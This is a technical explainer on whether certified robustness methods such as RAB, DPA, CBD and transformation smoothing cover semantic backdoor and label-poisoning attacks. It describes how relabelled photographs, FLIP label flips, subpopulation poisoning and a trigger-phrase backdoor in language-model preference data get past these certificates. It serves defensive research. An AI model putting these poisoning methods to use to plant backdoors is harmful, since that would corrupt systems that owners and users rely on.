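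Suppose the attacker takes 30 photographs of red or white cars, recolours the cars green with an image editor and labels them as frogs. If the recolouring changes 300 pixels in each image by 0.5 in all three channels, its L2 size per image is √(900 × 0.25) = 15, about 64 times the certificate's limit. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models would raise the limit per image to about 0.45, but the change would still be about 33 times that size.

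Adding more noise does not solve the problem. Covering the recolouring with the same vote shares would take a σ of 64, so the typical noise at each pixel would be 64 times the difference between black and white. No model could learn to recognise cars from such images, let alone produce a 90% majority.

Patch triggers have this problem too. A white 3 × 3 pixel square on a black background has an L2 size of √27, or about 5.2, which is more than 20 times the limit of 0.23. RAB covers faint or tiny triggers, semantic or not, but most triggers that a person could see in a photograph are too large for it.

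### Relabelled photographs have not changed

The 14 attacks by Sun and colleagues changed only labels. Every δᵢ is therefore zero, which makes the left side of RAB's condition zero. The condition then holds whenever pA is greater than pB, so the certificate applies to every prediction where the vote has a clear winner.

In Weber and colleagues' definitions, a poisoned example consists of an altered image xᵢ + δᵢ and a label chosen by the attacker. The training set used for comparison omits δᵢ but keeps the attacker's label. If δᵢ is zero, the two training sets are identical, so the guarantee is empty because it only compares a classifier with itself.

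For example, suppose 30 green cars in the training set are labelled "frog". Every noisy copy of the training set that RAB makes contains the same 30 false labels. If 90% of the resulting models classify a new green car as a frog, then pA is 0.9 and the prediction "frog" has a certified radius of 1.28. The certificate is valid, but the prediction is wrong. It would not count towards certified accuracy, but the owner of a deployed system usually has no true label to check it against.

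The comparison makes more sense for a patch trigger. If an attacker adds a sticker to photographs of stop signs and relabels them as speed-limit signs, leaving out δᵢ removes the sticker. The comparison model still trains on some mislabelled stop signs, but nothing in its data links stickers to speed-limit signs. With green cars, the trigger is part of the original photograph, so leaving out δᵢ does not remove it.

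Weber and colleagues write that a system protected by RAB can still be vulnerable to label flipping, and they leave a single certificate for both backdoors and label flipping to future work. Separate certificates for label flipping already existed. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes one by Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose method randomly flips each training label with a fixed probability and takes the consensus of the results.

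Attackers can also use label flipping to install triggers that are not semantic. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduce the FLIP attack, which changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 and none of the images. The trigger is a faint wave pattern that the attacker adds only to test images. To choose the labels, the attacker first trains models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data, then searches for labels that would make training on clean images follow the same path. Dey and Islam report that the attack made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. With a nine-pixel patch as the trigger, they measured a success rate of only 32%, although FLIP's designers had reported 99.9%.

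Every δᵢ is zero in this attack too, so RAB's condition holds. The noise that RAB adds during training might weaken the attack in practice, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

### A certificate that counts labels

The gap is not inherent in randomized smoothing. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) put everything an attacker might alter into one list: the pixels of the training images, the training labels and the pixels of the test image. They measure changes to this list in L0, the number of entries that differ, so a flipped label counts as one change, just as an altered pixel does. Relabelling 30 green cars therefore has a size of 30, not zero.

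Gaussian noise does not suit labels, because a class such as "frog" is not a quantity. Wang and colleagues instead keep each pixel or label with a probability of 90% and otherwise replace it with another value at random. They trained 10,000 small networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, each on a different randomly altered copy of 100 black-and-white training images. They could guarantee a correct answer for 36% of the test images if the attacker changed at most two pixels or labels, whereas the green-car attack changes 30 labels.

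The limit is so low because of the noise. Even if all 10,000 networks agree, at 99.9% confidence the true share of dissenting networks could still be as high as about 0.07%. In the worst case, those are the networks whose noise happened to reverse the same three entries that the attacker wants to reverse, which occurs in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the scrambled copies. Once the attacker has reversed the three entries, the noise leaves them that way in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the copies, which is 729 times as many. The dissenting share could grow by the same factor, to just over 50%, and change the answer, so with these settings even a unanimous vote could not certify three changes.

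More noise would raise the limit, but by the same reasoning, a certificate covering 30 flipped labels would require randomly replacing about a third of all pixels and labels, and nearly all the networks would still have to agree.

The comparison with green cars is a little unfair to the method, since two labels out of 100 is a larger share than 30 out of 50,000. But the certificate limits the number of changes, and a larger training set does not raise that limit for a given noise level and number of networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors and that the problem needs new theory. Unlike RAB, their certificate measures a relabelling attack sensibly, but it covers far too few changes.

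### New photographs have no original

RAB defines δᵢ as the difference between a poisoned image and its clean original. This definition doesn't cover an attacker who contributes new photographs. In the face-recognition experiments by Wenger and her co-authors, volunteers posed in sunglasses and the researchers labelled the pictures as somebody else. The volunteers were already wearing the sunglasses when they were photographed, so there is no clean original from which to calculate δᵢ.

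One could invent an original, but none of the options helps:

- **The same photograph with the sunglasses edited out.** The difference is then a visible object, which is too large for the certificate.
- **An unrelated honest photograph that the new one replaces.** This difference is likely to be even larger. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by a typical 0.3 at each of their 3,072 values, the L2 distance between them is 0.3 × √3072, or about 17.
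- **The new photograph itself.** Now δᵢ is zero and the label is false, so the guarantee is as empty as it is for relabelled images.

The same applies to the attack by Berta and colleagues, which adds pictures of flowers labeled "ship" to the training set of a vehicle and animal classifier. RAB's proof also assumes that the poisoned and clean training sets are the same size, so that each poisoned image can be paired with a clean one. The list used by Wang and colleagues also has a fixed length, and adding a new photograph would lengthen it.

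### Why a ball around the test image fails too

A certificate for the test image takes the trained model as given. If a backdoored model classifies a photograph of a green car as a frog, it probably classifies slightly altered versions of the photograph as frogs too, and the certificate then guarantees that the prediction stays wrong. Nobody has altered the photograph, so the certificate has no test-time change to protect against.

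To rule out the backdoor, a certificate centred on a car of another colour would have to include the green version, which requires a radius of 15 with the figures used above. Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet photographs at radii of up to about 3. Those images are much larger, so the distance between a car and its recoloured version would be even greater than 15.

A better proof would not solve this, because a ball of radius 15 contains images that should be classified differently. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that some small changes should change the answer, such as adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1". If the line is ten pixels long and two pixels thick, and turns those pixels from black to white, its L2 size is √20, or about 4.5. The result looks like a "7", but a classifier with a certified radius of 5 around the original digit would have to label both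 images "1".

The same conflict limits every accurate classifier. Suppose a model correctly classifies one photograph as a car, with certified radius R₁, and another as a frog, with certified radius R₂. Let d be the distance between the photographs. If R₁ + R₂ were greater than d, the certified balls around the photographs would overlap, and the model would have to classify any image in the overlap as both a car and a frog. So R₁ + R₂ can be at most d. If the photographs are 17 apart, the two radii average at most 8.5, but covering a change of colour requires a radius of 15.

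Changing a car's colour can alter an image nearly as much, in L2 distance, as replacing the car with a frog. A norm ball includes or excludes all changes of the same size, whether or not they alter what the image shows. Some newer certificates instead cover a chosen family of changes, such as rotations.

### What smoothing did to semantic backdoors

Sun and colleagues tested smoothing on their 14 backdoored networks, using the method of Cohen and colleagues. They tested it as an empirical defence, and the results do not contradict any certificate.

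Smoothing left the attack success rate unchanged in six networks: the two with green cars as the trigger, the two trained on sign language and the two trained on Caltech101. In a seventh, the larger of the two networks with the striped-wall trigger, the rate fell by 0.03 percentage points. It fell by more in the other seven.

| Trigger | Success rate before smoothing | Fall in success rate (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
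|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid shirts | 98% | 20.6 | −13.6 |
| Cars before a striped wall, smaller network | 100% | 16.7 | −0.1 |
| Digit 8 on blue | 98% | 13.6 | −1.4 |
| T-shirts with horizontal stripes | 94% | 11.1 | −8.5 |
| Digit 2 on black | 100% | 7.0 | −0.9 |
| "Keep left" on a dark background | 90% | 6.7 | +2.0 |
| "Turn left" on a dark background | 97% | 3.3 | +1.8 |

The average reduction over all 14 networks was less than six points. In the best case, with plaid shirts, the attack still worked about 77% of the time, and the network lost almost 14 points of accuracy on ordinary clothing. The noise may have obscured the fabric patterns that the network needed for both its normal task and the backdoor.

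The 16.7-point fall for the striped wall probably means very little. It is almost exactly one sixth, and Sun and colleagues' other results for this trigger are also close to multiples of one sixth, so they seem to have tested it on about six images. Smoothing may have corrected just one of them.

Smoothing does little here because the noise leaves the trigger in place. If we add noise to a photograph of a green car, every noisy copy still shows a green car, so the model assigns most of the copies to the attacker's class. Sun and colleagues give much the same explanation. Smoothing works against a change that moves an image just across a class boundary, because many noisy copies then fall back on the right side, but a semantic trigger usually moves the image well inside the attacker's class.

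### A certified detector

A defender could also try to prove that a backdoored model will be detected. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents the first backdoor detector with such a guarantee. The defender has the trained model and a small set of clean images, but not the training data.

1. Take one clean image from each class and make noisy copies of it. Xiang and colleagues used 1,024 copies of each.
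2. Record the share of copies that the model assigns to each class, and average these shares over all the images.
3. Take the largest average. In a clean model with four classes, the copies mostly stay in their own classes and this value is close to one quarter. In a backdoored model with a small trigger, many copies stray into the target class and raise the value.
4. Compare the result with the values for a group of clean models that the defender has trained. Raise the alarm if it is unusually high.

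The guarantee has the same form as the smoothing certificates. Let Δ be the largest L2 distance between a clean image and the same image with the trigger. Let π be the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present, taken from whichever class of image has the lowest share. Let s be the value above which the detector raises the alarm. The detector is certain to catch the backdoor if

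Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Xiang and colleagues chose a noise level of σ = 1.14 for CIFAR-10. The right side is about 2.2 when σ has that value, s is 0.4 and π is 0.95, so the detector would be guaranteed to catch any trigger smaller than 2.2.

The guarantee therefore assumes that the trigger is small and still works after noise is added. The smoothing results show that semantic triggers often survive noise, but recolouring a car changes the image far too much to meet the size condition.

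The guarantee also assumes that the trigger works on every class. In the attacks by Sun and colleagues, the model classifies green cars as frogs but still classifies green ships as ships. Here π is close to zero, because the lowest share comes from a class the backdoor does not affect. If π is 0.05, the right side of the inequality is about −1.6. A distance cannot be negative, so the detector is not guaranteed to catch the backdoor, however small the trigger is.

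The experiments used German traffic signs, house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and CIFAR-10. For each trigger, the table gives the share of backdoored models the detector caught and, in brackets, the share it was guaranteed to catch. The figures come from the most favourable settings Xiang and colleagues tried.

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, L2 size up to 0.75 | 100% (98%) | 100% (84%) | 98% (98%) |
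| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
| Small square | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |

The small square, a patch like the one on the stop sign, has the lowest certified rates. Xiang and colleagues attribute such low rates to the trigger's large size. The detector still caught most of these models, so the lack of a guarantee does not mean it would miss a semantic trigger. False alarms were rare on the first two datasets. On CIFAR-10, with the settings used for the last three rows, the detector also flagged a quarter of the clean models.

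Xiang and colleagues hope that certified detection and certified training will one day cover all backdoors between them, because the detector would be certain to catch strong triggers and the training would make weak ones ineffective. Semantic triggers are not covered yet, because they are strong enough to survive noise, while the detector's guarantee and RAB's both apply only to small changes.

### What the designers claimed

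None of these researchers claims to have covered semantic triggers. Weber and colleagues list the restriction to triggers of limited norm among RAB's limitations and suggest extending the method to semantic transformations. Xiang and colleagues name rotations and "subject-based triggers" as future work. The theorems are correct, but each proof covers only a specific set of changes, which readers may forget when a paper's summary says "certified against backdoor attacks".

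A more recent paper, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), removes some of the restrictions on the training side. Its certificate allows the attacker to add or remove up to R training examples, whatever they look like, and to change the test image by a limited L2 amount. The proof combines randomness in training with Gaussian noise on the test image, and tracks both with methods from differential privacy, a theory about how much any one record can affect a result.

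This certificate counts poisoned training examples, so it can cover a new photograph that has no clean original, and an example with a false label counts toward the limit. However, it still limits changes to the test image to a norm ball. In one experiment on MNIST, the ball's radius is 0.2, which is far too small to cover a pair of sunglasses or any other object added to a scene.

When the test image is an unaltered photograph of a green car, the change to it is zero, so the size of the ball is irrelevant and only the limit on training examples matters. Relabelling a photograph counts as removing one example and adding another, so this version of the certificate would cover the 30 green cars if R were at least 60.

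## Do certificates that limit the number of poisoned examples cover semantic triggers?

A poison-count certificate holds for any attack that adds, removes or alters up to a certain number of training examples, whatever those examples look like. A relabelled photograph of a green car counts the same as a relabelled stop sign with a sticker, so these certificates cover semantic triggers in principle. Whether they help in practice depends on how many poisoned examples they tolerate, and that number tends to be smallest for inputs with rare features, such as green cars.

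### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The best-known method of this kind is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It works as follows:

1. Split the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a part number from the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
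2. Train one model on each part. Fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give the test image to all k models and return the class with the most votes.

The part number of an example depends on nothing but that example. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, leaves the others exactly as they were, and can change at most one vote. In the worst case, one model switches from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer stays the same as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

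ρ = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down.

If the runner-up would win a tie, DPA first subtracts one vote from the vote gap. DPA adds no noise to the data, and its guarantee is deterministic, whereas RAB's certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

The formula uses only vote counts, so it does not depend on the size of the trigger or on whether the poisoned examples show sunglasses, jeans or a green car. A new photograph counts as one added example.

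Like RAB, DPA compares predictions on the same test image after training with and without the poison, and that image may contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects against backdoors if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. A green car should meet this condition, since a model trained on clean data would not be especially likely to classify it as a frog.

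### Counting relabelled cars

Suppose an owner splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 50 parts. A photograph of a red car gets 42 votes for "car" and 5 for "frog". The gap is 37, so the answer tolerates 18 poisoned examples, which could at worst bring the vote to 24 against 23. A photograph of a green car gets 27 votes for "car" and 20 for "frog", so that answer tolerates only 3 poisoned examples.

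The general form of DPA counts a flipped label as two changes, a removal and an addition, as does the certificate based on differential privacy. If the hash function used the label, the relabelled image could land in a different part and affect two models. By this count, the green car's certificate covers only one relabelled image. But the pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so a relabelled image stays in its part and can affect only one model. The same reasoning then covers three relabelled images.

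Both numbers are far below the 30 images that the green-car attack relabels. The red car's certificate is also too small. With 50 parts, any certificate would be too small, because even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 changes.

The attack might still fail. If the 30 relabelled cars fell into the 50 parts at random, they would reach about 23 parts and miss the other 27. The models trained on those 27 parts might still recognise a green car by its wheels and shape, in which case they would outvote the rest. The certificate cannot guarantee this outcome, because it assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different part and that a single one is enough to change a model's vote.

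### Why rare features have thin margins

The votes in this example are invented, but the margin for the green car is likely to be narrower even without an attacker. A part with 1,000 images contains 0.6 green cars on average, so more than half of the models were trained without one. Those models have to classify the green car based on cars of other colours, and some of them will get it wrong.

Rare kinds of input are also vulnerable in models that do not use voting. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attackers who want a model to fail on one kind of natural input and work normally on everything else. As with a semantic trigger such as a car's colour, the attacker does not need to alter inputs once the model is in use. Unlike with a semantic trigger, the attacker only wants errors, and the affected group need not share a feature that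 a person could name.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network on half of the training images and gave the attacker the other half. The attacker sorted these images into 100 clusters, grouping images that a network represents similarly, then added mislabelled images from one cluster to the training data. In the worst case, 126 added images, about 0.5% of the training set, cut accuracy on the cluster by 74 percentage points. When the attacker added as many mislabelled images as the cluster contained, accuracy on the five worst-affected clusters fell by 62 points on average. Accuracy on other images fell by only 1.3 points.

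Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defences. Suppose a dataset of n examples comes from k separate subpopulations, and a learner labels each subpopulation using only that subpopulation's examples. Some attack with at most n/k poisoned examples will change the classifier more often than not. If the smallest subpopulation is a share α of the data, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). If that subpopulation is 30 green cars among 50,000 images, 2αn is 60. Intuitively, the attacker can match each clean example with a mislabelled one, and the learner cannot tell which label is correct.

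The theorem applies only to classifiers with two classes. Real networks also do not follow its assumption exactly, since a network can learn about green cars from red ones. In the experiments, no subpopulation's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many poisoned examples as the subpopulation had members. The proof also does not account for human help. A model's owner could discover the attack by measuring accuracy on a carefully checked set of green-car photographs, but would first have to think to test green cars.

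### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a more general rule. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which any learner can classify it reliably. The conjecture states that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones for that input, up to a constant factor. It assumes the attacker knows what clean data look like and can add and remove examples.

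Suppose a model could learn about green cars only from green cars. They make up about one image in 1,700, so a learner would need roughly n = 1,700 images to see one. Dividing the 50,000 training images by 1,700 gives about 30, the number that show green cars. In that case, the conjecture implies that a defence can tolerate only about as many poisoned examples as there are clean examples of the feature. If the model can also learn about green cars from other cars, n is smaller and the tolerable number is larger.

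Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks:

- **Bijection uncovering.** There are k kinds of input and k labels, and the learner must work out which label belongs to which input. This takes a number of clean examples proportional to k, and poisoning a share of the data proportional to 1/k defeats any defence.
- **Instance memorization.** There are m unrelated inputs, so the learner has to memorise the label of each. The clean examples needed are proportional to m, and the share the attacker must poison is proportional to 1/m.
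- **Isotropic Gaussian classification.** Each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same width. The required number of clean examples grows as the two nearest classes become harder to tell apart, and the tolerable share of poison shrinks in proportion.

Each proof also excludes unreasonable learners, such as one that always gives the same answer whatever its training data. The researchers left the general case as a conjecture, which they supported with a theorem about any two versions of the world, such as one where green cars are cars and one where they are frogs. If the two versions differ in only a small share of examples, a learner needs many examples to tell them apart, while an attacker has to change only that small share to make one look like the other.

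*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture can overestimate attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy, because it treats each test input separately. The attacker can't prepare a different poisoned dataset for each input and must use a single one against all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses the same fact to give stronger guarantees for groups of predictions. Both points probably matter less for semantic triggers, because the same 30 relabelled photographs work against every green car.

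If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defence. An owner can make each part just large enough to learn from, which gives about N/n parts, and the vote then tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. Improving DPA would then require models that learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training on more varied, automatically altered copies of the images. For similar certified accuracy, the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on German traffic signs. The new models also trained for at least three times as many passes through the data and in smaller batches, so the altered copies may not account for all of the improvement.

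### The numbers reached on CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi report a median certified size, the largest number of changes at which at least half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified. Their second method, SS-DPA, covers only label flips, each of which counts as one change. It assumes that the images are trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled training set, and each model needs labels only for its own part.

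| Method | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, any poisoning | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 additions or removals |
| DPA, any poisoning | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 additions or removals |
| DPA, any poisoning | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| SS-DPA, label flips only | 50 | 89% | 91% | 25 flips |
| SS-DPA, label flips only | 250 | 86% | 90% | 124 flips |
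| SS-DPA, label flips only | 1,000 | 76% | 89% | 392 flips |

Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes but leaves less data for each model. DPA's models soon become too weak. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images, so there is no median to report. SS-DPA avoids most of this loss because its models share features.

SS-DPA's median certificate of 392 label flips is well above the 30 relabelled green cars, and an attack that only changes labels meets the method's assumptions. This is the most encouraging result for semantic triggers, but the median is taken over the whole test set, and the certificate for a green car could be much smaller. SS-DPA cannot certify against the FLIP attack, which changes 1,500 labels, because with 1,000 parts it can tolerate at most 500 flips.

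Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) improved the certificates for general poisoning in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by letting the parts overlap. Each example reaches several models, and the proof uses the votes of those particular models. For instance, an attacker trying to make the runner-up win gains nothing by changing a model that already votes for it. This raised the certified share of CIFAR-10 test images by up to 3.9 percentage points.

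The same paper compares DPA with certificates based on bagging, where each model trains on a random sample of the data. With 10 poisoned examples, DPA could certify a correct answer for more than 46% of test images, while the bagging methods could do so for less than 40%. With 20, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%. The bagging certificates also had a 0.1% chance of error.

Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, added a second round of voting. The first round picks the two leading classes, and every model then votes for one of them, even if it first voted for another class. In their best result with 50 parts, they trained 32 networks on each part and certified a correct answer for 48% of test images against 20 changes. Using overlapping parts without the run-off certified 20% of images.

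That result may be unusually favourable. With 16 networks per part instead of 32, the share was only 27%, although the same difference hardly mattered on traffic signs. Strictly counted, relabelling 30 cars makes 60 changes, and for that many changes their best method certified only 15% of CIFAR-10 test images, using 250 parts. If each relabelled image counts as one change, the total is 30, and the share lies between the 41% certified for 20 changes and the 26% certified for 40.

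For label flips, splitting the data into many parts may be unnecessary. DPA assumes that one flip changes a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts, using the same kind of model. Both are below SS-DPA's median of 392, even though the newer medians count only correctly classified images, which should make them higher.

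A single model trained on all the data did better in another respect, retaining some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues find the worst attack by flipping the labels that contribute most to a prediction. For a photograph of a green car, these probably include the labels of other green cars, which suggests that a semantic trigger based on green cars would do the most damage if the attacker flipped those labels.

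The method is harder to apply where labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied networks that classify connected items, such as papers that cite one another. Splitting one such dataset into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20%. Having the models supply labels for one another during training generally restored accuracy to 70–80%. But when the attacker could change both labels and connections, there were too few parts to certify much against even one change.

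### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt DPA to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tune a separate copy of a language model on each part of the data, and the copies vote on each token in turn. The certificate for a whole passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

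Stability means that the attacker cannot change the text at all, while validity means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models cast 13 votes for one token, 5 for a second and 2 for a third. Three poisoned examples can change at most three votes, so the first token still wins by at least 10 to 8. For a harmful token with no votes to win, the attacker would need to change seven votes, making the count 7 to 6. The certificate therefore tolerates three poisoned examples for stability and six for validity.

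The largest certified sizes come from an experiment on tool use, where a model must choose the right software function for a request. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to switch the result of the copies' vote to a different valid call, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 parts. The vote gave the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

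The guarantees were much weaker for three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters trained to give answers that people prefer, with the data split into only 20 parts. Against nine changed examples, plain voting certified that the first token would not change for 10% to 46% of prompts. Adding a run-off election raised this to 42% to 62%, but the stable text still averaged only about one token. Validity certificates covered eight or nine tokens.

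Ghitu and Wicker also tested the vote against a real backdoor attack. The attacker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the model would mention Donald Trump, immigration, Starbucks or Tesla whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" The trigger was this fixed phrase, so the experiment did not test a semantic trigger.

Success here is the increase in how often the model mentioned the chosen subject, compared with a model trained on clean data. In OLMo-1B, success for "Trump" fell from 35.7% with a single model to 1.5% with a vote among 20 models. Across all three models and all four subjects, voting kept success below 4% at the lower randomness setting and below 6% at the higher one.

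The certificate does not explain this improvement. A vote of 20 models can tolerate at most about ten changed examples, and here every part would have contained many poisoned ones. One possible explanation is that the vote suppresses any word that the models do not produce at the same point in a sentence. Another is that the 20 models had too little training to learn the backdoor, since each trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. Ghitu and Wicker compared the vote only with the fully trained model. Testing one model after 250 steps would help distinguish between the two explanations.

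In theory, the certificate covers a prompt on any topic, because it depends only on the votes. But Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers as an open challenge for language models.

### What the owner has to know and control

All these methods require the owner to train the models, and they reduce accuracy and need more computing. DPA with 50 parts classified 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the ordinary clean networks that Sun and colleagues trained reached 88% or 89%. With 250 parts, training the networks for a run-off election took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, and training those for the overlapping-parts method took 47 hours. Every prediction also requires running every model. The tool-use system with 500 models took 150 seconds to answer on one processor, while a single model took 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

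The owner also needs a rough estimate of how many examples an attacker could have poisoned. A certificate for 18 changes is reassuring only if the attacker could not have made more than 18. Knowing that poison makes up a tiny share of the data is not enough. Souly and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, as it had when they trained models from scratch.

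An owner who buys labels from a few contractors may be able to estimate this number, but one who collects data from the public web usually cannot. If the owner knows who supplied each example, they could put everything from the same supplier into the same part. The same proof would then give a certificate that limits the number of dishonest suppliers instead of the number of poisoned examples. This could help against attacks that need many poisoned examples, such as the face-recognition attacks by Wenger and her co-authors.

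None of this helps someone who buys or downloads a finished model, because a single model has no votes to count. Fine-tuning many copies of it on separate parts of the fine-tuning data does not solve the problem either. If the downloaded model contains a backdoor, all the copies may inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for preference training, for example, cover changes to the preference data but not poison in the data used to train the original model.

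## Can a certificate cover changes of meaning instead of small perturbations?

Someone who downloads a finished model can check how it responds to a particular kind of change, such as a change of colour, even though they cannot split up its training data. A certificate can cover every colour at once if it measures how far the colour shifts rather than how much the pixels differ. Researchers have built such certificates for brightness, rotation, hue and several other changes. A certificate of this kind rules out a trigger only if the trigger is one of the changes it covers.

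### One number instead of thousands

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). Adding 0.4 to every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.4 × √150,528, or about 155. Yet a single number, 0.4, describes the whole change, just as a single angle describes a rotation.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) represents such a change to an image x as a function φ(x, α), where α is a parameter such as the added brightness or the angle. The method looks for a range of α over which the prediction stays the same. The images in that range form a curve through the space of all images. If α is brightness, the curve around a photograph of a car contains only brighter and darker versions of that photograph, while a ball of radius 155 around it would also contain photographs of frogs. The certificate can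 therefore cover large changes without forcing the model to give different objects the same label.

### Noise on the parameter

TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing, adds random noise to the parameter and not to the pixels. For brightness it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and brighten or darken each one by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
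2. Let the model vote on the copies, and compute the bounds pA and pB as in ordinary smoothing.
3. The answer stays the same for every brightness change smaller than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The formula is the usual one, but the radius now measures a change in brightness. With σ = 0.4 and pB = 1 − pA, the leading class must win at least 84% of the votes to certify brightness changes of up to 0.4 in either direction.

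The proof works because brightness changes add up. If an attacker brightens an image by α and the smoothing then brightens it by a random β, the result is the original image brightened by α + β. The attacker has only shifted the distribution of random brightness changes by α, just as a pixel change shifts the distribution of noisy copies in ordinary smoothing. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is always equivalent to applying it once with some other parameter. Contrast changes, Gaussian blur and sideways shifts are also resolvable, as are combinations of these with brightness changes.

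Rotation does not qualify. A computer that rotates an image has to estimate new pixel values by blending neighbouring ones, so two rotations of 15° give a slightly different image from one rotation of 30°. Li and colleagues call rotation and scaling differentially resolvable, meaning that a resolvable change, such as adding a pattern of pixel differences, can account for the gap between any two rotated versions. They certify a range of angles in three steps:

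1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles within the range.
2. Use ordinary pixel noise to find a certified L2 radius around each rotated image. All of these images must receive the same label.
3. Prove that the image at every angle in between lies closer to one of the sampled images than the smallest of these radii.

The certificate is a chain of small norm balls along the curve. The third step is hard because nobody can check infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues calculate how fast the pixel values can change with the angle, which bounds how much the image can change between two samples. For CIFAR-10, they sampled 556 angles, and sampled more finely between them to bound the distance.

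Their ImageNet results come from 500 test images. The ordinary network they used for comparison was 74.4% accurate on unaltered images.

| Change covered | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the smoothed model on unaltered images | Accuracy of the ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
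| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 72.6% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 50.8% | 49.8% |

Certification works well for brightness changes. It lowers accuracy by only about two points and covers a change some 50 times larger, in L2 norm, than the largest radii that Cohen and colleagues certified. The results for rotation and scaling are much weaker. The pixel noise lowered the models' accuracy by more than 20 points, and the ordinary network's accuracy under the attacks that Li and colleagues tried was higher than the smoothed model's certified accuracy. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

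The brightness result also assumes that pixel values can rise above 1, whereas an image file caps them at 1, which is white.

### A car in every hue

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Recolouring a red car green is far too large a change for a norm ball to cover, but it can be described by a single number, a hue shift of 120°.

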